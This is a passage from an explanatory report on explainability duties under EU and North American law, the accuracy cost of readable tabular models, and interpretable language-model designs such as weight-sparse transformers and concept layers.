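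Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The vendor blog post *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026) lists the events to cover: risks and modifications, the provider's monitoring after sale, and the system's everyday operation. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months. That is short for a dispute like CK's, where more than five years separated the Austrian ruling from the CJEU's. Article 12 specifies particular log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as the input data that led to a match. For a credit model, it does not expressly require the log to contain the applicant's data, the model version or the explanation, although nobody could reconstruct a refusal without the data and the model version.

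Article 13 requires providers to make a system "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", its technical ability to provide information that helps explain an output. The phrase "where applicable" leaves unclear whether a system must have this ability.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These are sensible abilities to test, but the Act contains no pass mark for them. A provider could satisfy an assessor with a training course and an override button, without measuring how many wrong outputs the overseers catch.

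Article 86 is the only one of these provisions that the affected person can invoke. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision need not be fully automated, but it must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then owes the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

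The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the GDPR may limit its practical effect. It should matter most where the loan officer does weigh the score. But the officer could say that the applicant's income was too low and that a score also counted, without anyone explaining the score. It is unclear whether that covers the "main elements".

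In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the umbrella body for Europe's consumer organisations, argues for a demanding reading. Because the GDPR and Article 86 both use the word "meaningful", BEUC concludes that the CJEU's reasoning about CK applies to both. It argues that an explanation should tell the person enough to recognise a breach of the Act and complain to a regulator. BEUC also wants official guidelines under which deployers would explain decisions without being asked and give reasons if they refuse to explain.

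The argument from purpose is good, since a right to complain is little use to people who cannot tell whether anything went wrong. The argument from wording is weaker, because the GDPR grants information about the "logic involved", while Article 86 of the AI Act concerns the system's role and the decision's main elements, so a court could accept a less technical explanation.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

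The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. Articles 12, 13 and 14 now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions according to its press release *AI Act* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) gives the adoption date as 29 May 2026, but the Official Journal confirms the June dates.

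One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. According to the research note, only one had appeared by October 2026, on quality management. A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act, so the standards will probably determine most of what "sufficiently transparent" means in practice. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk are also still in draft, with the final version due in August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

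It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from the Austrian Sozialministerium, gives the date as 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not formally change that date because Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

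Under the amendment, if a system reaches the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act also applies to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts every credit-scoring system now in use from Article 86 until it is significantly redesigned. A claimant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, so the Article 86 right exists today. For now, someone refused credit by a fully automated system has a much safer case under the GDPR.

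The exemption for older systems is broad. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change, even though a bank that retrained its model on last year's loans could change thousands of decisions without changing the code.

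Umbrello and van de Poel's tax office might have few obligations under either law. Annex III does not list the selection of tax declarations for inspection, and one of the Act's recitals excludes systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings from the law enforcement category. The fraud detector is therefore probably not high-risk. It is also doubtful that the GDPR right applies if an inspector examines each flagged declaration and makes the decision. National administrative law may still require the inspector to give reasons for a penalty, but the office's reasons for explaining why the system flagged a declaration would be mostly ethical.

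### Proving that an opaque product caused an injury

Suppose a model in an insulin pump chooses each dose, and a patient collapses after receiving too much. To win compensation under product liability law, the patient has to prove that the pump was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This is very difficult if even the manufacturer cannot follow how the model chose the dose.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for the patient, who does not have to show that anyone was careless. As the law firm Covington (2025) explains, the directive covers AI and other software and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault.

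Once the patient has presented a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and, under Article 9, to present it in an understandable form. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the member states, notes that the manufacturer may have to organise its material for this purpose rather than just hand over existing documents. If the manufacturer does not disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes that the pump was defective.

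The patient may still be unable to prove the case from the disclosed evidence. Article 10(4) then requires the court to presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the point, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that the defect or link is likely. According to the directive's recitals, the patient does not have to explain the AI system's characteristics to establish the difficulty. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions (Hogan Lovells, *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

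Because the burden of proof is on the claimant, the patient would normally lose if nobody could determine why the pump set that dose. With the presumption, the manufacturer loses unless it produces evidence of its own, such as a log showing that the pump delivered a smaller dose than the patient alleges. The directive therefore makes poor records and unexplained behaviour more expensive for the manufacturer, although it does not require models to be explainable.

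The directive does not define "excessive" difficulty or "likely", so national courts will have to decide what they mean. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the difficulty, which may conflict with the directive because it generally forbids countries to set stricter or looser rules. Countries may differ over a defence that protects a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge at the time of release could not have revealed the defect. The defence could matter a great deal for behaviour that emerges in training. Germany is keeping it for most products, while Finland will continue to exclude it.

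The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not qualify on their own, so the directive would not have helped CK.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction changed this date from 9 December, which remains the deadline for member states to pass their own laws. In August, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so an injured person in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old national law. Courts should interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

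### Credit refusals in the United States and Canada

In the United States, the duty to give reasons for refusing credit applies whether or not a computer was involved. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them how to request these. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough. This is close to Robbins's view of the duty to explain.

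The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender must name a factor even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, but does not have to explain how it counted against them. A refused applicant may therefore learn that "length of credit history" was a reason without learning how long a history would have been enough.

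The commentary also lets lenders choose how to pick the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The two methods can give different answers. In this invented example, the pass mark is 65 and the applicant has 45 points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
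|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 26 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 22 | 25 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 18 | 20 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall is in credit history (12 points) when compared with people who just passed, but in income (20 points) when compared with all applicants. Either method is acceptable, and both describe the same scorecard correctly. With only three factors the lender could list them all, but a modern model may use hundreds of inputs, and the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A neural network also has no fixed points for each factor, so the lender first needs a separate method for dividing up the score, and different methods can give different results.

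Canada's federal financial regulator will supervise how institutions manage model risk under Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, reported in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. The regulator expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, rate each model's risk, and review the riskier ones more thoroughly. The guideline gives a refused applicant no right to an explanation, but it does cover problems that the reasons for individual decisions cannot reveal, such as a model that performs badly for a whole group. It leaves much of the judgment about how explainable a model must be to the institution.

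### How closely an explanation must match the model

The CJEU and the American commentary both require an account of what the lender actually did, but neither provides a test of faithfulness, which is how well the explanation matches what the model computed.

Suppose a lender uses an opaque network, trains a simple model to imitate it, and takes its stated reasons from the simple model. The two agree on 95% of applications. For the other 5%, the reasons come from a model that would have made the opposite decision. Even where the two agree, the network may have relied on different inputs. Read literally, "actually applied" rules this method out. That reading would also threaten many other post-hoc explanations, because most of them approximate the model, and the CJEU did not discuss whether an approximation can be good enough. Article 86 is looser still, because the AI Act sets no limit on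 how approximate an explanation may be, although one that is simply false can hardly be "meaningful".

The applicant is badly placed to notice an unfaithful explanation. CK had reason to be suspicious because she received a good score but was still refused. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a poor score with plausible but wrong reasons, she would probably have believed them. In a product liability case, the injured person's experts have a chance to examine the evidence, but only after the injury.

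That leaves most of the checking to authorities, which can rerun a decision only if the lender has kept the inputs and the model version. A lender that wants to defend its explanations should store both, along with the reasons it gave, for as long as the applicant can bring a claim. It also needs to set its own minimum standard for how faithfully an explanation reflects the model, since no regulator has set one.

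## Choosing a model for tabular data: does a readable model cost accuracy?

A lender can ensure that its stated reasons match its model by using a model that people can read, because the model's calculation is then the explanation. Designers often avoid such models because they expect them to be less accurate. On tabular data (rows and columns, such as loan applications or tax declarations), the loss of accuracy is often small, although the newest opaque models have increased it.

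### Models that people can read

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the computer checks in order until one applies. A sparse decision tree is a small set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. An additive model gives each input its own score and adds up the scores. People can work through small models of any of these kinds by hand, but a tree with a thousand branches is hardly easier to follow than a neural network.

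The simplest additive model is linear regression, in which each input's score rises or falls along a straight line. A generalised additive model replaces the lines with curves:

g(p) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here x₁ to xₘ are the inputs, each f is a curve learned from the data, and β₀ is a starting value. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, g(p) is usually the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). *DNAMite* (2024) calls a model "glass-box" if a collection of simple plots describes it completely. An additive model qualifies because a designer can plot every curve.

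The explainable boosting machine, which Amsterdam chose for screening welfare applications, learns its curves from very small decision trees. It starts by making the same prediction for everyone. It then fits a small tree to the remaining errors, using a single input such as income, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the prediction. It does the same with each of the other inputs in turn, then repeats the whole cycle many times. Since each tree uses only one input, the program can add the income trees together into one income curve.

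Suppose such a model predicts whether applicants will default on a loan (the numbers here are invented). The starting value is −2.0. An applicant gets +0.4 for income, −0.3 for existing debts and +1.1 for two late payments, for a total of −0.8, or a 31% chance of default. With no late payments, the late-payment score would be −0.2, the total −2.1 and the chance of default 11%. The lender can tell the applicant exactly how much the late payments mattered, without a separate method for dividing up the score.

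Adding up separate curves fails when the effect of one input depends on another. Eight in the morning is a busy time for bike hire on a working day but not on a Sunday, and no single curve for the hour can show this. The boosting machine can add a limited number of surfaces, each depending on two inputs. In Koike's tests (*BAM*, 2026), allowing these pairs cut its error on bike-hire data from 99.8 to 49.4. A model with pairs is still additive, but people have to read heat maps as well as curves. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance when interactions among many inputs dominate the data.

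Even when a model can be plotted, people may not understand the plot. Koike complains that the learned surfaces are often so jagged that experts cannot check them against what they know. BAM, Koike's alternative, allows only smooth hills and valleys, each over at most two inputs. With 15 of these, its error on the bike data was 66.0, much lower than that of single curves but higher than that of the boosting machine with pairs. So even among readable models, a more readable one can be less accurate.

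The reader also has to understand the model's inputs. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, give the example of a loan refused because the applicant's "character" was too low. They asked people to rate how well they understood each input in two datasets, then took the ten most predictive inputs and kept the five that people understood best. The resulting models still classified well, but the researchers have not yet tested whether users find the explanations more helpful.

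### Breiman against Rudin

The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He had helped invent a standard method for growing decision trees, and he gave them an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls a necessary trade-off a myth in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, the secret reoffending score. Elaine Angelino, Rudin and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the best short rule list, and ran it on the records of several thousand defendants in Florida. It found these rules:

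- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict re-arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict re-arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

The rule list and COMPAS are each right about roughly two defendants in three. A defendant can check the list in a few seconds and object to it. A 19-year-old man with no earlier offences might reasonably say that his age and sex are poor grounds for keeping him in jail.

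However, COMPAS is a weak benchmark. Predicting "no re-arrest" for everybody would be right for just over half of these defendants, so neither method predicts well. The comparison shows that courts gained little or no accuracy from a secret score with 137 questions, but it does not rule out a more accurate opaque model. Two models with equal accuracy can also be wrong about different people.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, makes the narrower claim that very sparse models do about as well as complicated ones on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes, where cases with identical inputs can turn out differently. Rudin saw this when predicting manhole fires in New York from dispatchers' notes and electrical records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. But engineers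 could read the simple model, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as simple. Rudin suspects that Breiman was thinking of linear models and ordinary trees, but Rudin's own definition covers any model that fits on a sheet of paper, including additive models with curves. Both could be right, because additive models with curves may often be as accurate as opaque models even if linear models are not.

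### The Rashomon set

Breiman himself supplied the idea behind Rudin's main argument. He noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the best:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

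F is the collection of models we are considering, L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and ε is the margin allowed above that error. If the best model gets 19% of cases wrong and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that gets at most 20% wrong.

A large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model because simple functions can approximate many complicated ones. For example, if a wiggly curve and all the curves close to it predict well, and that region is large enough, it will usually include a smoother curve. Rudin describes a proof of this kind, in which each sufficiently large region of good complex models contains at least one good model from a simpler class.

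Noise makes such sets larger, partly because it narrows the gap in accuracy between models. Suppose outcomes follow a complicated rule, except that chance reverses 40% of them. The complicated rule is then right 60% of the time. A simple rule that agrees with it in 95% of cases is right 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 40% = 59% of the time, which is one percentage point less. Without the noise, the rules would be right 100% and 95% of the time, a gap of five points.

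According to Rudin, noise also has an indirect effect. It makes complex models more likely to learn chance patterns in the training data and fail on new cases, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler models. A larger share of those simpler models perform about equally well.

The argument does not guarantee an accurate simple model for any particular dataset. It fails if the simple class cannot come close to the good complex models, as single curves could not on the bike data. It is also weaker when outcomes contain little noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so if a model misreads one photograph in twenty, noise in the outcomes does not explain the errors. Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate in vision and language, and readable language models raise separate problems. Even where a good simple model exists, finding it may take a lot of computing.

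A large Rashomon set also makes decisions harder to explain. If a lender could have chosen among hundreds of equally accurate models, some of them would have approved an applicant whom the chosen model rejected. The applicant can learn from the chosen model why it rejected them, but not why the lender picked it over the others.

### What a readable model can reveal

Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research worked on a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were at high risk, to help decide whom to admit to hospital. He told Communications of the ACM that the model associated a history of asthma with a lower risk of death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had received care faster, which lowered their death rate.

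The researchers noticed the asthma rule because a rule-learning program had written it in a form they could read. They had also trained a neural network that predicted deaths more accurately, but they decided not to use it on patients. It had presumably learned the same pattern, and perhaps other dangerous ones that nobody could see.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the problem. The asthma rule was true of the hospital's past patients, so it improved the model's accuracy on held-out records. It would have become dangerous once doctors followed the model and sent patients with asthma home without the fast treatment that had protected earlier patients. When using a model changes the treatment that shaped its data, some of an opaque model's advantage in measured accuracy may come from patterns like this, and that advantage then overstates the model's practical value.

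Deleting the asthma variable before training would not have helped much, because a model can learn the same pattern from related variables, just as a postal district can stand in for ethnicity. Caruana therefore advises leaving as many variables as possible in the model and examining how it uses them. In an additive model, the designer can find the asthma score and correct it after training.

This worked because doctors know that asthma is dangerous. Robbins's objection still applies where nobody can tell good reasons from bad ones. For example, a tax inspector who saw that declarations filed in March received higher scores might not know whether this reflected fraud, old inspection habits or chance.

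### How large the gap is

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of readable models. It covers nine methods for predicting quantities on 137 datasets and seven methods for yes-or-no outcomes on 79 datasets, with more than 700,000 training runs. For quantities, explainable boosting machines ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came next, along with an additive neural network and a regression with added powers and products of the inputs. Plain linear models were near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, the boosting machine was slightly ahead, but most of the others were too close together to rank. Dataset characteristics, such as size or linearity, did not help predict which method would perform best, so a designer has to try several.

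Billa and colleagues also measured what they call an "interpretability tax" in computing time. A program that searches for the best sparse tree took about 100 times as long as one that grows an ordinary tree. Even so, final training took no more than 300 seconds per model, the limit the researchers set. A bank that retrains once a year would hardly notice the extra time, although one that retrains every hour might.

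Rudin argues that Breiman underrated decision trees because his 1984 program chose one split at a time and never searched for the best tree overall. In the same benchmark, optimal trees were much smaller than ordinary ones but slightly less accurate. Better searching made the trees easier to read, but the results don't show that they deserve more than the B Breiman gave them for prediction.

Billa and colleagues tested no opaque models, so their results cannot measure any loss of accuracy from choosing a readable model. They cite *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) as strong evidence against a trade-off, though for additive models rather than readable models in general.

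TabArena, a public leaderboard, compares readable and opaque models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (*TabArena*, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks. They score models with Elo ratings, as in chess, so a 400-point lead means a model should win about ten times for every loss. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (*TabAbax*, 2026) reprint the leaderboard in presenting their own model. The last column below shows how much of each model's error would disappear, on average, if users switched to the best method for each dataset.

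| Model | Can people read it? | Elo rating | Avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, the top-ranked model | No | 1,957 | 4% |
| XGBoost, tuned | No | 1,336 | 18% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | Yes | 1,220 | 21% |
| Random forest, default settings | No | 1,000 | 28% |
| Linear model, tuned | Yes | 949 | 35% |

XGBoost adds up hundreds of trees that each combine several inputs, and it has long been a standard choice for tabular data. Its 116-point lead over the boosting machine means it should win on about 66% of datasets, but the difference in avoidable error is only three percentage points. Rudin's position holds up fairly well against this kind of opaque model.

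The boosting machine does less well against Kumo-Tabular, which should beat it on nearly 99% of datasets. Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a large network trained in advance on a great many tables. It makes predictions for a new table by reading the labelled rows as examples, without retraining. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex networks had not made progress on many noisy problems and could not. Given the leaderboard results, that is now hard to maintain as a general rule, although most of the datasets are small or medium-sized, and tabular foundation models do best with little data.

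These ratings are a limited guide to real decisions. An Elo rating counts wins regardless of margin. TabArena also mostly scores how well models rank cases or estimate probabilities, and a better ranking may change few approvals. Erickson and colleagues included only datasets they could fairly split at random. This excludes problems that change over time, such as tax fraud, which changes when people learn what triggers an inspection.

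### Foundation models that show their examples

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, tried to make a foundation model partly readable. Their system, KernelICL, keeps most of the network, which converts each row of the table into a list of 512 numbers. It replaces the opaque final step with a weighted average:

prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

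Each y is the known outcome of a past case, and its weight w is larger if the network places that case close to the new one. One version uses only the nearest cases and weights them equally. If four of the five past cases nearest to an applicant ended in default, the predicted chance of default is 80%.

The researchers tested the system on 55 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They also calculated what share of the training cases effectively contributed to each prediction.

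| Final step | Accuracy | Share of past cases used |
|---|---|---|
| Original opaque step | 83.05% | Not applicable |
| All cases, with closer ones weighted more | 82.87% | 28.6% |
| Nearest cases, number tuned for accuracy | 82.79% | 11.9% |
| Five nearest cases | 81.28% | 0.28% |

When the number of cases is tuned for accuracy, the system makes 26 more errors per 10,000 decisions than the opaque version. But if the training data contain 10,000 rows, each prediction then uses about 1,200 past cases, more than anyone will read. An official could read five cases, but with only five the system makes 177 more errors per 10,000. It is still about as accurate as XGBoost with default settings, which scored 80.99%.

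This system is only partly interpretable, because an official can see which past cases influenced the result but not why the network treats them as similar. Miftachov and colleagues examined this in data on diabetes. The five patients nearest to a new patient resembled that patient most closely in blood glucose and body mass index, which are known risk factors, whereas a simple nearest-neighbour method gave these factors no special weight. That is reassuring for one dataset, but a network could equally group loan applicants by a proxy for ethnicity. A lender also could not simply show an applicant the five cases, because they contain other people's data.

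### Putting a price on the gap

A designer cannot tell from published averages how much accuracy a readable model will lose on a particular problem. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, moving to additive ones, and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity. A designer can follow this advice by fitting good readable and more complex models, measuring the gap in accuracy, and working out its practical consequences.

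Both kinds of model should be tested with settings that let them perform well. Billa and colleagues report that an earlier study ranked the boosting machine below a rival, and they attribute this to a setting that kept it from using any pairs of inputs. The test data should also resemble the data the model will be used on. For example, a tax office that will apply its detector to next year's declarations should train on older years and test on the latest one.

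Suppose a lender tests two models on the same 10,000 applications (all numbers from here on are invented). The opaque model makes 1,900 errors and the readable one makes 2,000. To estimate the uncertainty in this gap of 100 errors, the lender needs only the cases where exactly one model is wrong. If only the readable model is wrong in 450 cases and only the opaque model is wrong in 350, the standard error of the gap is about √(450 + 350), or 28, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 45 to 155 errors. With 1,000 applications and the same proportions, the gap would be 10 errors, with a 95% margin of plus or minus 18, so the lender could not tell whether the readable model was less accurate.

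Staff who can read the reasons may correct some of the errors. The readable model breaks even when

c_R = 1 − (E_O / E_R) × (1 − c_O)

where E_O and E_R are the numbers of errors the opaque and readable models make, and c_O and c_R are the shares of those errors that staff correct. If staff catch none of the opaque model's errors, they need to correct 5% of the readable model's, which brings 2,000 down to 1,900. If they catch 10% of the opaque model's errors, 1,710 remain, and they need to correct 14.5% of the readable model's. The calculation is sensitive to the original gap. If the opaque model made only 1,600 errors and staff caught none of them, the readable model would need a correction rate of 20%.

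Staff can also overrule correct decisions. The readable model gets 8,000 applications right, and if staff wrongly overturn 1% of those, they add 80 errors. They would then have to correct 9% of the model's mistakes instead of 5% to match an opaque model that nobody overrules. The lender should therefore measure both rates with its own staff, because a readable model prevents errors only if they use its reasons to correct it.

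Errors also differ in cost. If a wrong refusal costs the lender €500 in lost profit and a bad loan costs €5,000, then 100 extra errors cost between €50,000 and €500,000, depending on the mix. The lender can compare this with the cost of building and checking explanations for the opaque model. But this comparison leaves out the harm to wrongly refused applicants, who may lose a house or pay a higher rate elsewhere.

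In the break-even calculation, readability counts only as a way to reduce errors. A designer who has made explicability a constraint may have to choose the readable model even if staff never correct enough errors to make up for its lower accuracy. The people who set the constraint can then use the calculation to see how many extra errors it causes and decide whether to keep it.

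## Language models built to be readable, and what that costs

Additive models and rule lists suit tables because each column means something. A language model works on text, and nobody can plot a curve for every sentence an applicant might write. Developers who want a readable language model have instead tried removing most of the network's connections, making its predictions pass through named concepts, and keeping the reasoning it writes before an answer in plain language. The extra computing power these methods need ranges from almost none to a thousand times what an ordinary model uses, depending mostly on how much of the computation people can see.

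A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each list. At the end, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. The numbers in between are hard to read, probably because a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons that also respond to unrelated things.

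### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with few connections can send information to only a few places, so training is less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

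To test whether this made the models easier to read, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. In one, it must close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python uses different commands for adding to each.

For each task, a second program searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task to a fixed standard. The program froze each neuron or channel outside the circuit at its average value, so that it carried no information about the text being processed. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary "dense" model that predicted Python equally well overall.

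In training, the model learned a procedure for closing quotation marks that is simple enough for a programmer to have written by hand. Its circuit has 12 nodes (neurons, or channels that carry numbers between layers) and 9 edges (nonzero weights that connect them). An early layer computes two numbers for each token. The first is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention step uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The model closes the quotation with a double mark if the copied number is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

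When the researchers reversed the test by freezing only the circuits, performance on the tasks collapsed. The small circuits are therefore both sufficient and necessary for the tasks.

Another circuit helps the model close a list that may contain other lists. It estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would misjudge the depth in long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. The circuit showed the researchers where to look for a failure that ordinary testing might have found eventually.

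The evidence covers a small part of what these models do. Gao and colleagues worked through circuits for only three of the 20 tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Freezing neurons at their averages is a fairly lenient check. A stricter check would give the neurons their values from other texts instead, and the researchers say their circuits do not fully pass such tests.

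In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights instead of chosen tasks. They set one weight to zero, found the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. A rule that applied to more than half of all positions did not count.

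About 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models reliably passed the test, as did about 10% in another sparse model. In two dense models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training clearly helps, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in the better model still have no reliable short description. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Much of this gap comes from the hardware. AI chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Better training methods would narrow the gap, but the researchers argue that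 even a chip designed for sparse networks could not match chips built for dense ones, because it would need extra space for wiring.

The researchers conclude that such models are unlikely ever to match the abilities of the best AI systems. Their models had at most tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they had trouble keeping larger ones readable. No such model is on sale for practical work such as reading receipts at a tax office.

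A sparse model might still help people study an ordinary one. In an early experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translator between them at each layer. They changed the number that represented the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one, which then became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second experiment of this kind had a weaker effect. If the method scaled up, a developer could pay to train a readable copy of one important behaviour and leave the rest of the model opaque.

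### Passing predictions through named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, leaves most of the transformer as it is and adds a layer just before the final scores. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe its model Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights. The added layer splits the transformer's final list of numbers, h, into three lists:

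h = k + u + r

Here k is a weighted sum of concepts with names, u is a weighted sum of concepts without names, and r is the remainder. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying h by that token's own list of weights, w, and adding up the products. The score therefore splits in the same way:

h·w = k·w + u·w + r·w

The part from k splits further into one contribution per named concept. Suppose a lender's model is drafting a letter and the next word is "refused". With invented numbers, its score might break down like this:

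| Source | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Missed payments (named concept) | 1.6 |
| Formal correspondence (named concept) | 0.5 |
| Unnamed concepts | 2.4 |
| Remainder | 0.5 |
| Total | 5.0 |

As in an additive model, the split is exact.

The concept names come from a system called Atlas. A language model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages of text, and Atlas grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the whole training text, about 1.5 trillion tokens. Training penalises Steerling-8B whenever its named concepts disagree with these labels.

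Madsen and colleagues tested whether Atlas's concept names make sense to people by showing volunteers the words most associated with a concept and asking how well different names fitted. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and the names of closely related concepts averaged 2.72. This suggests that Atlas's names are mostly sensible, at least for the concepts in the sample.

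The split is exact only because Madsen and colleagues define the remainder as whatever is left of h after subtracting the concepts. The parts would add up perfectly even if the concepts were random lists of numbers. The split is informative only if the named concepts account for a good share of the score. Training makes this more likely by penalising parts of h that the concepts leave out and by sometimes discarding the remainder.

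However, the company's measure of success counts unnamed concepts as explained. In the example above, the measure gives 4.5 out of 5.0, or 90%, but named concepts account for only 42%. Someone would still have to work out what the unnamed concepts stand for, which naming was meant to make unnecessary. An auditor should ask for the named share separately.

A named concept can also carry information that its name does not suggest. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The concept's reported contribution would be numerically correct, but a reader would misunderstand it. Similarly, a lender that switched off every concept related to ethnicity could not be sure that it had removed ethnicity from the model, because other concepts inside the network might still stand in for it, as postal districts can.

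The layer also shows only the model's last step. The lender can see that "missed payments" raised the score, but not how the transformer classified the letter as being about missed payments. Madsen and colleagues state that they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

Besides reading the concepts, a developer can strengthen or weaken one while the model is running, without retraining it. These changes need testing too. When the researchers simply subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, the scores of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" went up. They fixed this by subtracting only from the scores of words that the concept favoured.

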